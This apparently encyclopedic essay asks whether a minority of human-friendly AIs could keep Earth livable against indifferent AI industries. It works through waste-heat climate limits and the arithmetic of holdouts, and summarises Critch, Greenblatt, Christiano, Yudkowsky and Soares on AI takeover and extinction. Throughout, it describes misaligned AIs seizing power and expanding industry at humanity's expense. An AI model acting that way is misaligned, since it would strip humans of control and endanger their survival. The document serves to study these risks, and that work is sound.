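# Can a minority of human-friendly AIs keep Earth habitable?

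## The problem and the terms it uses

In research on AI risk, a multipolar scenario is a future in which many AI systems hold power instead of one. Writers have mostly asked whether people would survive such a future if the AIs did not care about them. The outcome is harder to judge if most of the AIs are indifferent to people but a few want them to live. Suppose these AIs run a fast-growing industrial economy and compete with one another. They all share one planet with humans, and the heat and fumes that any of them release reach everybody else.

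The friendly minority is the group of AIs that want humans to survive and that hold less than half of total power, where power means usable energy, industry and force combined. A polluter is any AI or AI-run firm whose activity makes Earth less livable, whether or not it intends harm. All the energy that industry uses eventually becomes waste heat, which the planet can only shed by radiating it to space, so cleaner technology can't remove the problem. If an industry starts at 20 terawatts (TW), roughly what humanity uses now, and doubles its energy use every year, after ten years it uses about 20,000 TW, a sixth of the 121,000 TW of sunlight that Earth absorbs. The one-year doubling is an assumption to keep the arithmetic easy, not a forecast, and a slower economy would reach the same point later.

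### An economy without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, described one way such an economy could come about in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software first automates the work of managers. Companies that decline to use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from outside their network, which Critch calls the production web. Meanwhile, people receive so many cheap goods that it is very hard to bring a legal case against anyone. By the time humans agree that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Humans then gradually run out of arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which the machines do not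 need.

Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being abandoned by the companies. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce offsets these changes. This is a problem for a friendly minority, because if one company in the web slows down out of consideration for humans, its rivals take over its business and the oxygen still runs out. Critch thinks two remedies are complementary and arguably both necessary: giving the agents strong preferences against human extinction, and reducing the competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Having a friendly minority only partly achieves the first remedy and leaves the second undone.

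The minority's most obvious strategy, guarding a territory of its own, could fail even if no hostile machine ever got in. Suppose it settles the surviving humans on an island the size of New Zealand and defends the coast perfectly. On another continent, a polluter runs furnaces that consume oxygen and give off heat. The polluter has no interest in the island and may not know that anyone lives there. But winds mix the air, so the islanders end up breathing the oxygen-depleted air and die.

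Ordinary fortifications do not have this defect, or at least more money can fix the defects they have. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) discusses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in the Second World War because they did not extend along the Belgian border. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it, since an attacker will go for the gap. France might therefore have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. Finishing the wall around the island would not bring a similar gain, because the harm can reach the island without passing through a gap.

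### The offense-defense balance

Security scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for, informally, the relative ease of attacking and defending. The older definitions concern land. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance in this older notation is 3:1 and favors the defender.

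Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize this. Suppose an attacker invests *A*, a defender invests *D*, and the attacker can expect a degree of success *F(A, D)*. For a fixed level of success *S\**, the balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves *S\** against that *D*. A larger number means an easier attack, so the example above comes out as one third. For pollution, the natural reading of the balance is the amount a defender must spend to cancel one unit of a polluter's spending. If that amount is 1, a minority with a tenth of total power cannot keep up with the other nine tenths, but if it is a hundredth, the job takes about 9% of what the minority has.

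This may not apply to a polluter that means no harm. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay on conflict between humans and AIs, uses the crude example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. Humans would have to spend enormous amounts on controlled environments, and most would probably die anyway, while an AI that no longer needed human labor would barely endanger itself. A commenter objected that this resembles what humans did to rainforests and buffalo, which was competition for resources in a shared environment and doesn't really fit the terms "offense" and "defense". The essay's author granted that relations between species might be the better model in the limit, but replied that humans, as the incumbents, are still in the position of defenders, so what their defense would take matters.

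The reply seems right, and the formula supports it, since nothing in *F(A, D)* refers to a motive. The ratio still has a meaning if we replace *A* with industrial activity and success with damage to the air. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also allows for catastrophe without an attacker. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers a profitable process whose side effects are disastrous worldwide and hard to regulate, in a world with no reliable mechanism for protecting global commons. In the category he nicknames "worse global warming", a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the corresponding claim about a single AI in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life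 would destroy it.

Intent still matters in two ways, both of which make a polluter easier to defend against than an attacker. An attacker studies the defense and strikes where it is weak, which a polluter has no reason to do. A polluter also gains nothing from the damage itself, so it may accept a cheaper way of getting what it wants. But a polluter's factories earn profits that pay for more factories, whereas an army is an expense. The defender's spending on repair usually brings no such return. A spending ratio that looks affordable in the first year may be ruinous after the polluter's industry has doubled a few times, unless the friendly minority's own industry grows about as fast.

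There is also no single offense-defense balance, because it depends on the objective. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a recent essay on AI and biotechnology, illustrates this with invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous country costs the invader three times what the defense costs, but seizing all of it costs the same as the defense, because the country's small population is then spread too thin. The objective matters just as much on a polluted planet, where keeping the whole of Earth livable takes a different amount of resources than keeping some people alive indoors.

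The same essay points out that either side can be the attacker, so any pair of opponents has two balances. Suppose the mountainous country now attacks, and its neighbor must spend six units on defense for every unit the attacker spends. The neighbor then faces odds of three to one when it attacks and six to one when it defends, so defending is twice as bad for it. A friendly minority could be in the same position if it were poor at stopping factories by force and even worse at cleaning up after them. In that case, it could not decide what to do from the cleanup figure alone.

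Defenders of a planet are also at a disadvantage because people need breathable air, tolerable temperatures and water all at once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post about using well-behaved AIs to counter hostile ones, makes a similar point about takeover. Its "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defense fails if the offense can win in just one domain that suffices for takeover. The same logic applies to habitability, since a minority of AIs that repaired the air but neglected the heat would still fail to keep people alive. The post also concludes that the balance between offense and defense remains uncertain, and that a world of many AIs might face an existential threat even after researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AIs pursue the goals people intend.

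### How much a little concern buys

Ryan Greenblatt makes a fairly strong argument that things would not come to this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He supposes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. If they care nothing for humans and have no outside incentive to spare them, he expects everyone to die, most likely as a byproduct of industrial expansion. But he thinks the AIs would probably care a little, either because of their own preferences or because some other party would reward them for it. That would usually be enough, since the AIs would give up very little by sparing people compared with what they stand to gain in the long run.

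Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least this small motivation, and about a 20% chance that it isn't enough if they do. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, he estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction and expects around half of all living people to die. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The 85% figure is very much open to dispute, since one reader who shared much of the reasoning put the chance of the AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

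Greenblatt thinks that AIs' slight concern for humans would not keep humans alive if the AIs are so impatient that even a month's delay matters greatly to them, or if they are bad at acting on tiny priorities. It would also fail if several AIs compete in a massive industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by trying to keep humans alive. This last case is very close to the friendly minority's situation. Greenblatt does not say how much of his 20% comes from it, and anyone who assumes such a race from the start cannot take much comfort from the 70%. He adds that if even some AIs want fast expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight it.

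In a separate online exchange he said that in an all-out race, people might need huge shelters to survive while the oceans boil, and that these might take more resources than an AI would have available for humans if it gave them only a millionth or a billionth of its concern. He was nevertheless "pretty optimistic" that the AIs would coordinate before damage on that scale killed everyone. This is a personal judgment, and people's survival could depend on it. Without shelters, humans would die long before the oceans boiled, so the AIs would have to reach an agreement well before then.

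The same exchange also raised the worry that competition would weed out the AIs that care about people. Greenblatt answered that any AI which cares mostly about long-run power can do whatever its rivals do to keep that power, so a little kindness need not put it at a disadvantage. The other participant accepted this for patient, strategically competent AIs but doubted that the earliest ones would be like that. If the earliest AIs are as short-sighted as people, competition may select on their values, and a friendly minority could shrink before it gets the chance to bargain.

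### Slow extinction, fast extinction, and one AI in ten

Critch is much less hopeful than Greenblatt. In 2024 he estimated a chance of about 35% that humanity loses control of one of the first very capable AI systems and dies out as a result. He gave a further 50% to a slower process, in which people keep control at first but gradually cede the economy to machines until pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills them. Together these leave a 15% chance of survival. He expected most of the slower risk to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. The numbers are his own forecast and don't come from a model that others could check.

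A commenter objected that something else would kill everyone before the slow process could finish. The commenter argued that technology powerful enough to run an economy without humans would also provide weapons that are very hard to defend against, and that somebody would use them, deliberately or by accident. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but his forecast also included deaths as late as 2050, from a process that had become irreversible well before then.

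The objection is serious for humans on their own, but somewhat weaker if powerful AIs are on their side. An armed attack has an identifiable attacker, whom a friendly minority with its own weapons can threaten with retaliation. That threat doesn't stop ten thousand factories from each giving off slightly too much heat. So a minority strong enough to prevent an armed attack could plausibly still face a gradual loss of habitability.

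Whether any AIs would be friendly is a separate dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, address it in an online supplement, *What if there are lots of different AIs?*. They argue that a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals are no better for people than one, and that at least some of the AIs must specifically want people to survive and flourish. If developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, perhaps humanity could get a tenth of the universe, provided the good ones struck a deal on its behalf. They think present methods fall far short of one in ten, because developers grow AIs by training and cannot build a chosen goal into them.

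They may be right, in which case there is no friendly minority to discuss. But even if they are wrong and one AI in ten does care, their conditional hope does not transfer easily to Earth. A party with a tenth of the power might well get a tenth of the stars, much as Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption would suggest, but the atmosphere can't be divided into shares with separate temperatures. Either the air stays fit for people nearly everywhere, or the minority has to shelter them from it.

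That leaves the minority with five courses of action. It can set the limits it will defend, based on how much heat, pollution and loss of resources people can live with. It can pay polluters to stay within those limits, which is harder if there is a holdout, a polluter that refuses a deal the others accept. It can coerce the polluters. It can let them continue and offset the damage by repairing the air and putting up a sunshade, material in space that reduces the sunlight reaching Earth. Or it can give up on keeping the outdoors habitable and move people into enclaves, sealed habitats where they can survive.

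## How much heat, air pollution and resource loss Earth can take

Before a friendly minority can bargain or fight over damage to Earth, it has to decide how much it will tolerate. The limit on heat is the easiest to calculate.

### Warming from energy use

A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it takes in. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre (*S*). Because the planet is a sphere, the average over its whole surface is a quarter of that, and clouds, ice and land reflect a fraction *A*, about 0.3, straight back to space. This leaves 238 watts per square metre. To this Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add the heat *Q* that industry releases per square metre:

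*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

The right-hand side is the heat that escapes to space when the surface has temperature *T*. The constant *σ* relates an object's temperature to how much it radiates, and *τ* is the share of that radiation that gets past the greenhouse gases. If we solve the equation once with waste heat and once without, and divide one result by the other, *τ* cancels. Let *q* be waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and *T*₀ today's average temperature of 288 K (15 °C). The warming is then

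Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1]

A small percentage increase in heat raises Earth's absolute temperature by about a quarter of that percentage, so 1% more heat makes Earth about 0.25% warmer.

Humanity's present energy use is only 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much. But if energy use reached 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 1.2 petawatts (PW, a thousand terawatts), the formula gives 0.7 K of warming. At 10%, or 12 PW, it gives 7 K. An industry that starts at 20 TW passes these levels after about six and nine doublings, or six and nine years if it doubles every year.

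Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against Flanner's climate simulations of how much industrial heat alone would warm the continental United States and western Europe by 2100. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 K, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, but the formula's result is a fifth to a third lower than the simulated warming, and the test covers only two regions. The formula probably underestimates warming by more for Earth as a whole, because wind carries some of a region's extra heat to its neighbors but can't carry heat away from the planet.

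Their main result assumes much slower growth. They find that if a civilization's energy use grows by 1% a year, its planet stops being habitable within about 1,000 years after that growth starts. For Earth, they count from around 1800, when humanity used about 0.7 TW. At 1% annual growth from that level, waste heat would cause 6 K of warming after about 970 years. Starting from today's 20 TW, it would take about 630 years. An industry that started at 20 TW and doubled every year would cause the same warming in nine years.

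More efficient machines would make little difference. Balbi and Lingam note that cutting waste heat by a factor of ten barely affects their conclusions. In an economy that keeps doubling, such a cut would allow only 3.3 more doublings before waste heat returned to the same level. Even this overstates the gain, because the useful work ends up as heat too.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since they use sunlight that Earth receives anyway and warm it only by being darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's best case, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it delivers, which allows less than two extra doublings of energy use. Real panels add more heat per watt and need a lot of land. If they turn a fifth of the sunlight at ground level into electricity, supplying 1.2 PW would take about 34 million square kilometres, nearly a quarter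 of all land. Wind turbines add little heat, but all the world's winds carry only about 1 PW.

### What the climate adds

The formula assumes that Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect stay as they are today, but both would change as the planet warms. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam therefore say their figures are best read as underestimates.

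The Sun will brighten by about 10% over the next billion years, and astronomers have simulated how this will affect Earth. Their simulations also give a fair idea of what industrial heat would do, because an extra watt of waste heat enters the energy balance in the same way as an extra watt of absorbed sunlight. The match isn't perfect, because factories release heat at the surface, day and night, and not mainly in the tropics.

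Gomez-Leal, Kaltenegger and colleagues (2019) ran such simulations with a simplified global climate model in *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets*. In that model, doubling carbon dioxide, which has the same effect as 3.7 watts per square metre of extra heat, warms Earth by 2.1 K. Scaled in proportion, waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight would cause about 1.4 K of warming, or about 2 K using the more usual central estimate of 3 K for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both figures are two to three times the warming that the bare formula gives. The extra heating would roughly equal that from all the greenhouse gases humans have added so far.

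Beyond that, the warming accelerates. With 5% more sunlight, the model's average temperature was 303 K, compared with 291 K in its simulation of the present climate, and nearly all snow and ice had gone. With 15% more sunlight, it was 320 K. Interpolating between these results gives about 20 K of warming for a 10% increase, compared with 7 K from the formula.

People cool themselves by sweating, but when the air is hot and humid enough, sweat evaporates too slowly and even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate by Sherwood and Huber that about 12 K of warming would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. Other research they cite suggests that a rapid warming of only 6 K could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, because species depend on one another. By the bare formula, waste heat would have to reach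 18% of absorbed sunlight to cause 12 K of warming, but in Gomez-Leal and colleagues' model 5% is enough.

There is a case for defending a limit as low as 1%. The climate at that level is worse than today's, but people can still live and farm in most places. After a little over two more doublings, it reaches 5%, where many people can't go outdoors. With one-year doublings, a minority that set its limit at 3% would have less than a year to react if that limit proved too high.

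Much of the scientific literature is about a more extreme limit, the runaway greenhouse. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) describe the mechanism in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*. Once the air contains enough water vapor, it blocks heat radiation from the surface at all wavelengths. Only the upper atmosphere can then radiate to space, and it emits at most about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the ground gets. If the planet absorbs more than that, the temperature keeps climbing until the oceans have evaporated. Dry subtropical regions delay the runaway because they emit more heat than this maximum. In the team's simulations, the runaway starts at about 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, 10% more than today's 341.

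Other models give different limits. In *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016), Earth-like climates exist only up to an average temperature of about 298 K, and 3 to 5% more sunlight makes the climate jump to a much hotter state. In *Delayed onset of runaway and moist greenhouse climates for Earth*, Wolf and colleagues simulated 15.5% more sunlight and got an average of 312.9 K, with no runaway greenhouse. Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, found no runaway even at 21%, though the average exceeded 360 K (87 °C).

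*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) compared several climate models and found that simple ones, with no more than one spatial dimension, generally overstate the warming from a brighter Sun. It also gives heat limits of 323 K for most land plants and 338 K for all of them, far above what people could survive outdoors. A planet can keep liquid water and still have a climate "unfriendly to humans", according to NASA's article *Under the Bright Lights of an Aging Sun*.

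The disagreement between 3% and 21% matters much less here than it does to an astronomer who wants to know when life on Earth will end. An industry starting at 20 TW reaches 3% of absorbed sunlight after about seven and a half doublings and 21% after a little over ten, so with one-year doublings the difference is about three years. Water loss matters even less. In a moist greenhouse, water vapor reaches the stratosphere, sunlight breaks it up and the hydrogen escapes, but Gomez-Leal and colleagues calculate that losing the oceans this way would take more than a billion years.

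In the 2016 simulations, once the model's climate had jumped to the hot state, it jumped back only after sunlight fell well below the level that triggered the jump, to somewhere between today's value and 3% above it. If Earth behaves like this, a polluter that crossed the threshold and then returned to just under it would leave the planet hot.

Temperature also lags behind waste heat, because the ocean takes time to warm. Warming its top 50 metres by 1 K takes about 200 million joules per square metre. Waste heat at the 1% line supplies that much in just under three years, and at 10% in a little over three months. Temperature readings would therefore understate the problem while the industry was growing, so the minority would do better to monitor the polluters' energy use. Waste heat stops as soon as the factories do, and the upper ocean would then cool over years, provided that the climate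 had not jumped to a different state.

### Why a few holdouts are enough

Suppose most of the AIs agree to stop growing, but a fraction *f* of the industry refuses and keeps doubling. Without a deal, the whole industry would grow from its current production *P* to the limit *L* in log₂(*L*/*P*) doublings. The holdouts start from *fP*, so they need log₂(*L*/*P*) + log₂(1/*f*) doublings. The deal therefore delays reaching the limit by log₂(1/*f*) doublings, whatever the limit is.

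If half of the industry stays unrestrained, a deal in which the rest stops growing protects Earth for one additional doubling time. The gain is 3.3 doubling times if a tenth stays unrestrained, 6.6 if a hundredth does, and about 20 if a millionth does. If industry doubles every year, persuading 99% of it to stop growing would protect Earth for less than seven additional years.

The rule is slightly optimistic because it ignores the heat from firms that have stopped growing but still run. This heat hardly matters if they stop early. But if they stop only when total waste heat reaches 90% of the limit, holdouts with 1% of the industry would use up the remaining 10% in 3.6 doublings.

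The argument's weak point is the assumption that the holdouts can keep doubling on their own. One percent of 20 TW is 0.2 TW, about what Spain uses, and an economy of that size might struggle to make everything it needs if the other 99% refused to trade with it. Shortages of ore, chips or skilled machines could slow its growth, which would leave much more time. At 1% growth a year, a doubling would take 70 years and the same 6.6 doublings would take about 460. But Critch's production web becomes dangerous because its firms can supply one another, and advanced AIs should manage without imports better than Spain could.

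The holdouts would not need much land either. If their plants give off 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, enough plants to take Earth to the 1% line would cover 1.2 million square kilometres, about the area of South Africa. So a deal that covers nearly everyone does little good unless someone can also stop or slow the rest. The same is true for any pollutant whose output grows with the industry.

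### The air

Greenhouse gases add directly to the heat problem. Gomez-Leal and colleagues calculate the extra heating from carbon dioxide with the standard formula, which is 5.35 watts per square metre times the natural logarithm of the factor by which its concentration has grown. By this formula, waste heat at the 1% line adds as much heating as a 56% rise in carbon dioxide.

If the industry kept today's mix of fuels, its emissions of about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would double each time it doubled in size. After five or six doublings, they would cause as much heating as the waste heat at the 1% line, depending on how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants absorbed. Greenhouse gases would therefore be about as urgent as waste heat, and possibly more so. Known fossil fuel reserves would also run out after roughly six doublings. To continue, the industry would have to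 switch to something like nuclear power, which gives off heat but little carbon dioxide. But the carbon dioxide already released would stay in the air for centuries, so its effects would be harder to undo than those of waste heat.

Some other gases are much stronger. Sulfur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, stays in the air for around a thousand years or longer. About 110 million tonnes of it would have the same effect as waste heat at the 1% line. Leaks are now around 9,000 tonnes a year. If they grew in step with the industry, they would take about 13 doublings to reach that amount, and Earth would have overheated long before then. But emissions of this gas don't have to rise with energy use. A polluter that found a profitable new use for it could reach 110 million tonnes much sooner, and an agreement that covered only heat would not prevent this.

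The same is true of chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. The atmosphere holds only about 3 billion tonnes of it. In the 1980s, industry seriously damaged the ozone layer while producing about a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. An economy a hundred times larger that used them again could do great harm before its waste heat mattered. Since substitutes already exist for most uses, this limit is probably among the easier ones to enforce.

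How far a toxic gas spreads depends mostly on how long it lasts. Winds mix the air within a hemisphere in a month or two and between hemispheres in about a year. Sulfur dioxide, which comes from burning coal and smelting metal, usually leaves the air within days, so a settlement on another continent is fairly safe from it. A poison that lasts for years would reach everybody. Raising the worldwide concentration of a gas as heavy as air by one part per million would take about 5 billion tonnes of it, more than twice the weight of steel the world produces each year. That is a lot for most poisons, but an industry that has doubled several times could produce it.

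Carbon dioxide is harmful at high concentrations. US workplace rules limit average exposure over an eight-hour shift to 5,000 parts per million, about twelve times the present outdoor level. With today's fuels, the industry would raise the outdoor level to that limit after nine or ten doublings, if it found enough carbon to burn.

Burning fossil fuels can't use up much of Earth's oxygen. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels currently uses around 38 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the supply would last over 30,000 years. If fuel use doubled every year, oxygen would fall much faster, but the fuel would run out first. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly the upper end of estimates for all fossil fuels, would remove only about 3% of the oxygen. That is a much smaller reduction than people live with permanently in Andean cities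 where each breath contains about a third less oxygen than at sea level.

The atmosphere's oxygen would not run out quickly if all plants died. The decay of everything now alive would use up about 0.1% of it, and people would starve long before they suffocated.

Though an AI economy would contain an enormous amount of steel, its rusting would not add to the net loss of oxygen. Rust consumes oxygen, but most iron ore is already iron oxide, and smelters have to remove that oxygen to make steel. If they use electricity, the oxygen goes into the air, and the steel takes the same amount back when it rusts. If they use coal, the oxygen from the ore leaves as carbon dioxide, and the loss over the whole cycle equals what burning that coal would have used anyway.

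Iron from a metallic asteroid is one exception, because it never added oxygen to Earth's air and so would remove some as it rusted. A polluter could also dig up sedimentary rock and burn its organic matter, which is enough to consume all the oxygen in the air many times over. But that organic matter is thinly spread, and burning that much would overheat the planet before the oxygen ran out.

Humans could therefore in principle run short of oxygen, as in Critch's story, but heat would most likely kill them first. The counts below all start from today's industry.

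| Limit | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide heats Earth as much as the 1% line, with today's fuels | 5 to 6 |
| Waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight | 6 |
| Waste heat at 5%, about 12 K of warming in the model of Gomez-Leal and colleagues | 8 |
| Waste heat at 10% | 9 |
| Carbon dioxide at the workplace limit, with today's fuels | 9 to 10 |
| Oxygen down by 7%, below which US workplace rules call air oxygen-deficient | 11, but the fuel runs out first |

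Waste heat is therefore the first limit that polluters can't avoid by switching fuels. The gases could reach their limits earlier, but a polluter can usually replace them at a modest cost. Every factory releases heat, so the minority has to plan mainly around energy use.

### What a border can and cannot protect

Some of the resources people need, such as farmland and mineral deposits, stay in one place, so keeping them is the ordinary military problem of holding territory. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so feeding 100 million people at present yields would take 200,000 square kilometres of good soil, somewhat less than the area of New Zealand. A minority that controlled a tenth of the world's land could feed a large population if the weather stayed tolerable. People also need far less metal than a growing industry does.

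Fresh water is mostly in this group. A neighbor upstream can drain or poison a river unless its whole basin lies within the border, and no border can protect rainfall from changes in the global climate. If the rain failed, the minority could remove salt from seawater, using little energy by the standards of such an industry. Loss of fresh water alone is therefore unlikely to end human life outdoors.

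Controlling territory can also help indirectly, because a polluter needs land, ore and cooling water, and whoever controls these can limit how fast it grows. If the industry ran entirely on ground-based solar panels, it would need all the land on Earth about two doublings after reaching the 1% line, so limiting its land would limit its heat. With compact power plants, the polluter could do its damage from a territory the size of South Africa, and the minority's control of all other land would not protect the people living there from the heat.

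Heat and long-lived gases cross every border, so holding territory protects against them only if it includes every place they could come from. A minority with less than half of total power would have to win a war or make a deal to control all those places. Otherwise, it must remove the gases or reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, for instance with a sunshade.

No one can fence off Earth's sunlight either, because it crosses 150 million kilometres of space that others may want to use. Balbi and Lingam point out that a civilization could keep growing by moving its energy use into space, where it can spread its waste heat over a far larger area than Earth's surface. That would be very good for people, at least for a while. If that expansion went far enough, it would lead to a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures much of its light.

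Such a structure would affect Earth in opposite ways depending on where it was. Collectors orbiting farther out than Earth wouldn't block its sunlight, but they would warm up and radiate heat, some of which would reach Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that only this arrangement could keep the collectors cool enough to work well while allowing life on Earth to continue. His example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon, and would generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 K.

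A complete sphere at that distance would be far worse. If it absorbed all sunlight and released all of it as heat, it would settle at about 270 K, roughly the freezing point of water. Earth would then receive 300 watts per square metre of heat from every direction, more than it now absorbs from the Sun. The energy-balance formula gives a surface warming of about 65 K. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* gives a warming of 140 K for the large complete sphere that Peters considers, and nobody could live outdoors in either case.

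If collectors closer to the Sun than Earth covered a tenth of the sky around the Sun, evenly spread, Earth would lose a tenth of its sunlight. Whether Earth would also cool depends on where the captured energy ends up. If the collectors use it on the spot, they give it off again as heat, and Earth gets back about as many watts as it lost, but as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use. If they send the energy elsewhere, or point their radiators away from Earth, the lost sunlight would cool Earth by about 7 K before feedbacks, and spreading ice would cool it further. Complete coverage would kill green plants at any temperature. The collectors could leave a gap for Earth, and how much their owners would give up by doing so affects how easily the minority could compensate them.

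This danger would come much later than the heat from industry on the ground. Capturing even 1% of the Sun's output would take more than 37 doublings of today's energy use, over 31 more than reaching the 1% line on Earth. If energy use doubled every year and the minority could get industry to move off the planet in time, it would gain about three decades before it had to worry about losing sunlight.

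## Paying polluters to hold back

A friendly minority that wants to pay polluters to spare Earth has to offer them at least as much as they would lose by sparing it. The published estimates of that loss are tiny, but they are for AIs as a group, and a single polluter with rivals could lose far more.

### What sparing Earth costs

While arguing with Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion into space by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals.

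Greenblatt's figures in his notes for Redwood Research are similar. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he expects the AIs to lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources. Nearly all of that loss comes from the delay rather than from giving up Earth's own materials. He says preserving Earth takes more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which takes more than keeping them only as digital copies, which might take perhaps a trillionth.

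A month's delay can lose so little because the resources are galaxies. The universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies still reachable are about 16.5 billion light-years away. That limit shrinks by roughly one light-year each year. Waiting a year therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume, and waiting a month loses about one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

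If the AIs later surround the Sun with collectors, they also have to let some light through to Earth. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but the gap would have to be a larger fraction of the layer than that because the Sun is a disc, not a point. A layer at Mercury's distance would need to leave about one part in 73,000 of its area open for Earth to get full sunlight. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, but collectors farther out could catch it. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit faster than Earth, so they could keep the gap open by turning edge-on as they passed between Earth and the Sun.

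### Gifts and sales

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not spare Earth merely because it would give up little by doing so. He compared Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77.18 of the roughly $170 billion held by the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Arnault will not send you $77.18 merely because he can afford to. If he spent that much on a cookie, the main reason would be that he wanted it, not that he was rich.

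This is a good argument against expecting a gift. Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could buy their sunlight, which he compares to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might get more than $77 of enjoyment from it and still refuse, because he can buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. But Yudkowsky notes that this principle assumes the workers go on existing. Once there were cars, it wasn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to live on, and human labor may likewise be worth less to an AI than the sunlight that people need.

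Besides labor, a friendly minority can offer energy, computer chips or launches into space, all of which are useful to a polluter that wants to grow. Arnault would presumably sell a $77 item for $100, unless the $23 profit wasn't worth his time. Similarly, the minority has to compensate the polluter for its loss and for the trouble of making and enforcing a deal, and the trouble may well be the larger part.

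One of Yudkowsky's points does apply to paying polluters. When Europeans reached the Americas, peaceful trade was not always more profitable for them than taking the land. A polluter that can seize the minority's power plants won't agree to pollute less in exchange for their electricity. To buy protection, the minority therefore needs enough force to keep its own property, though probably less than it would need to shut down everyone else's factories.

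Soares had a different objection to Christiano. He doubted that an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on what humans want just because a trillionth of its concern was for them. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish in some way he liked better. An AI could likewise always find a use for its resources that it slightly prefers, and so may never spend any on what humans want.

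In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that set aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want" might interpret that phrase badly. It might grant any wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or edit people until it found them more agreeable.

A sale avoids most of this objection, because the polluter doesn't have to like humans or understand what is good for them. It only has to keep its energy use on Earth below a limit, which the minority can write into the contract. Whether the survivors then live well depends on the minority. If the minority cares about humans in a slightly wrong way, the objection applies again, and no deal with polluters can fix that.

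### When the strong prefer to trade

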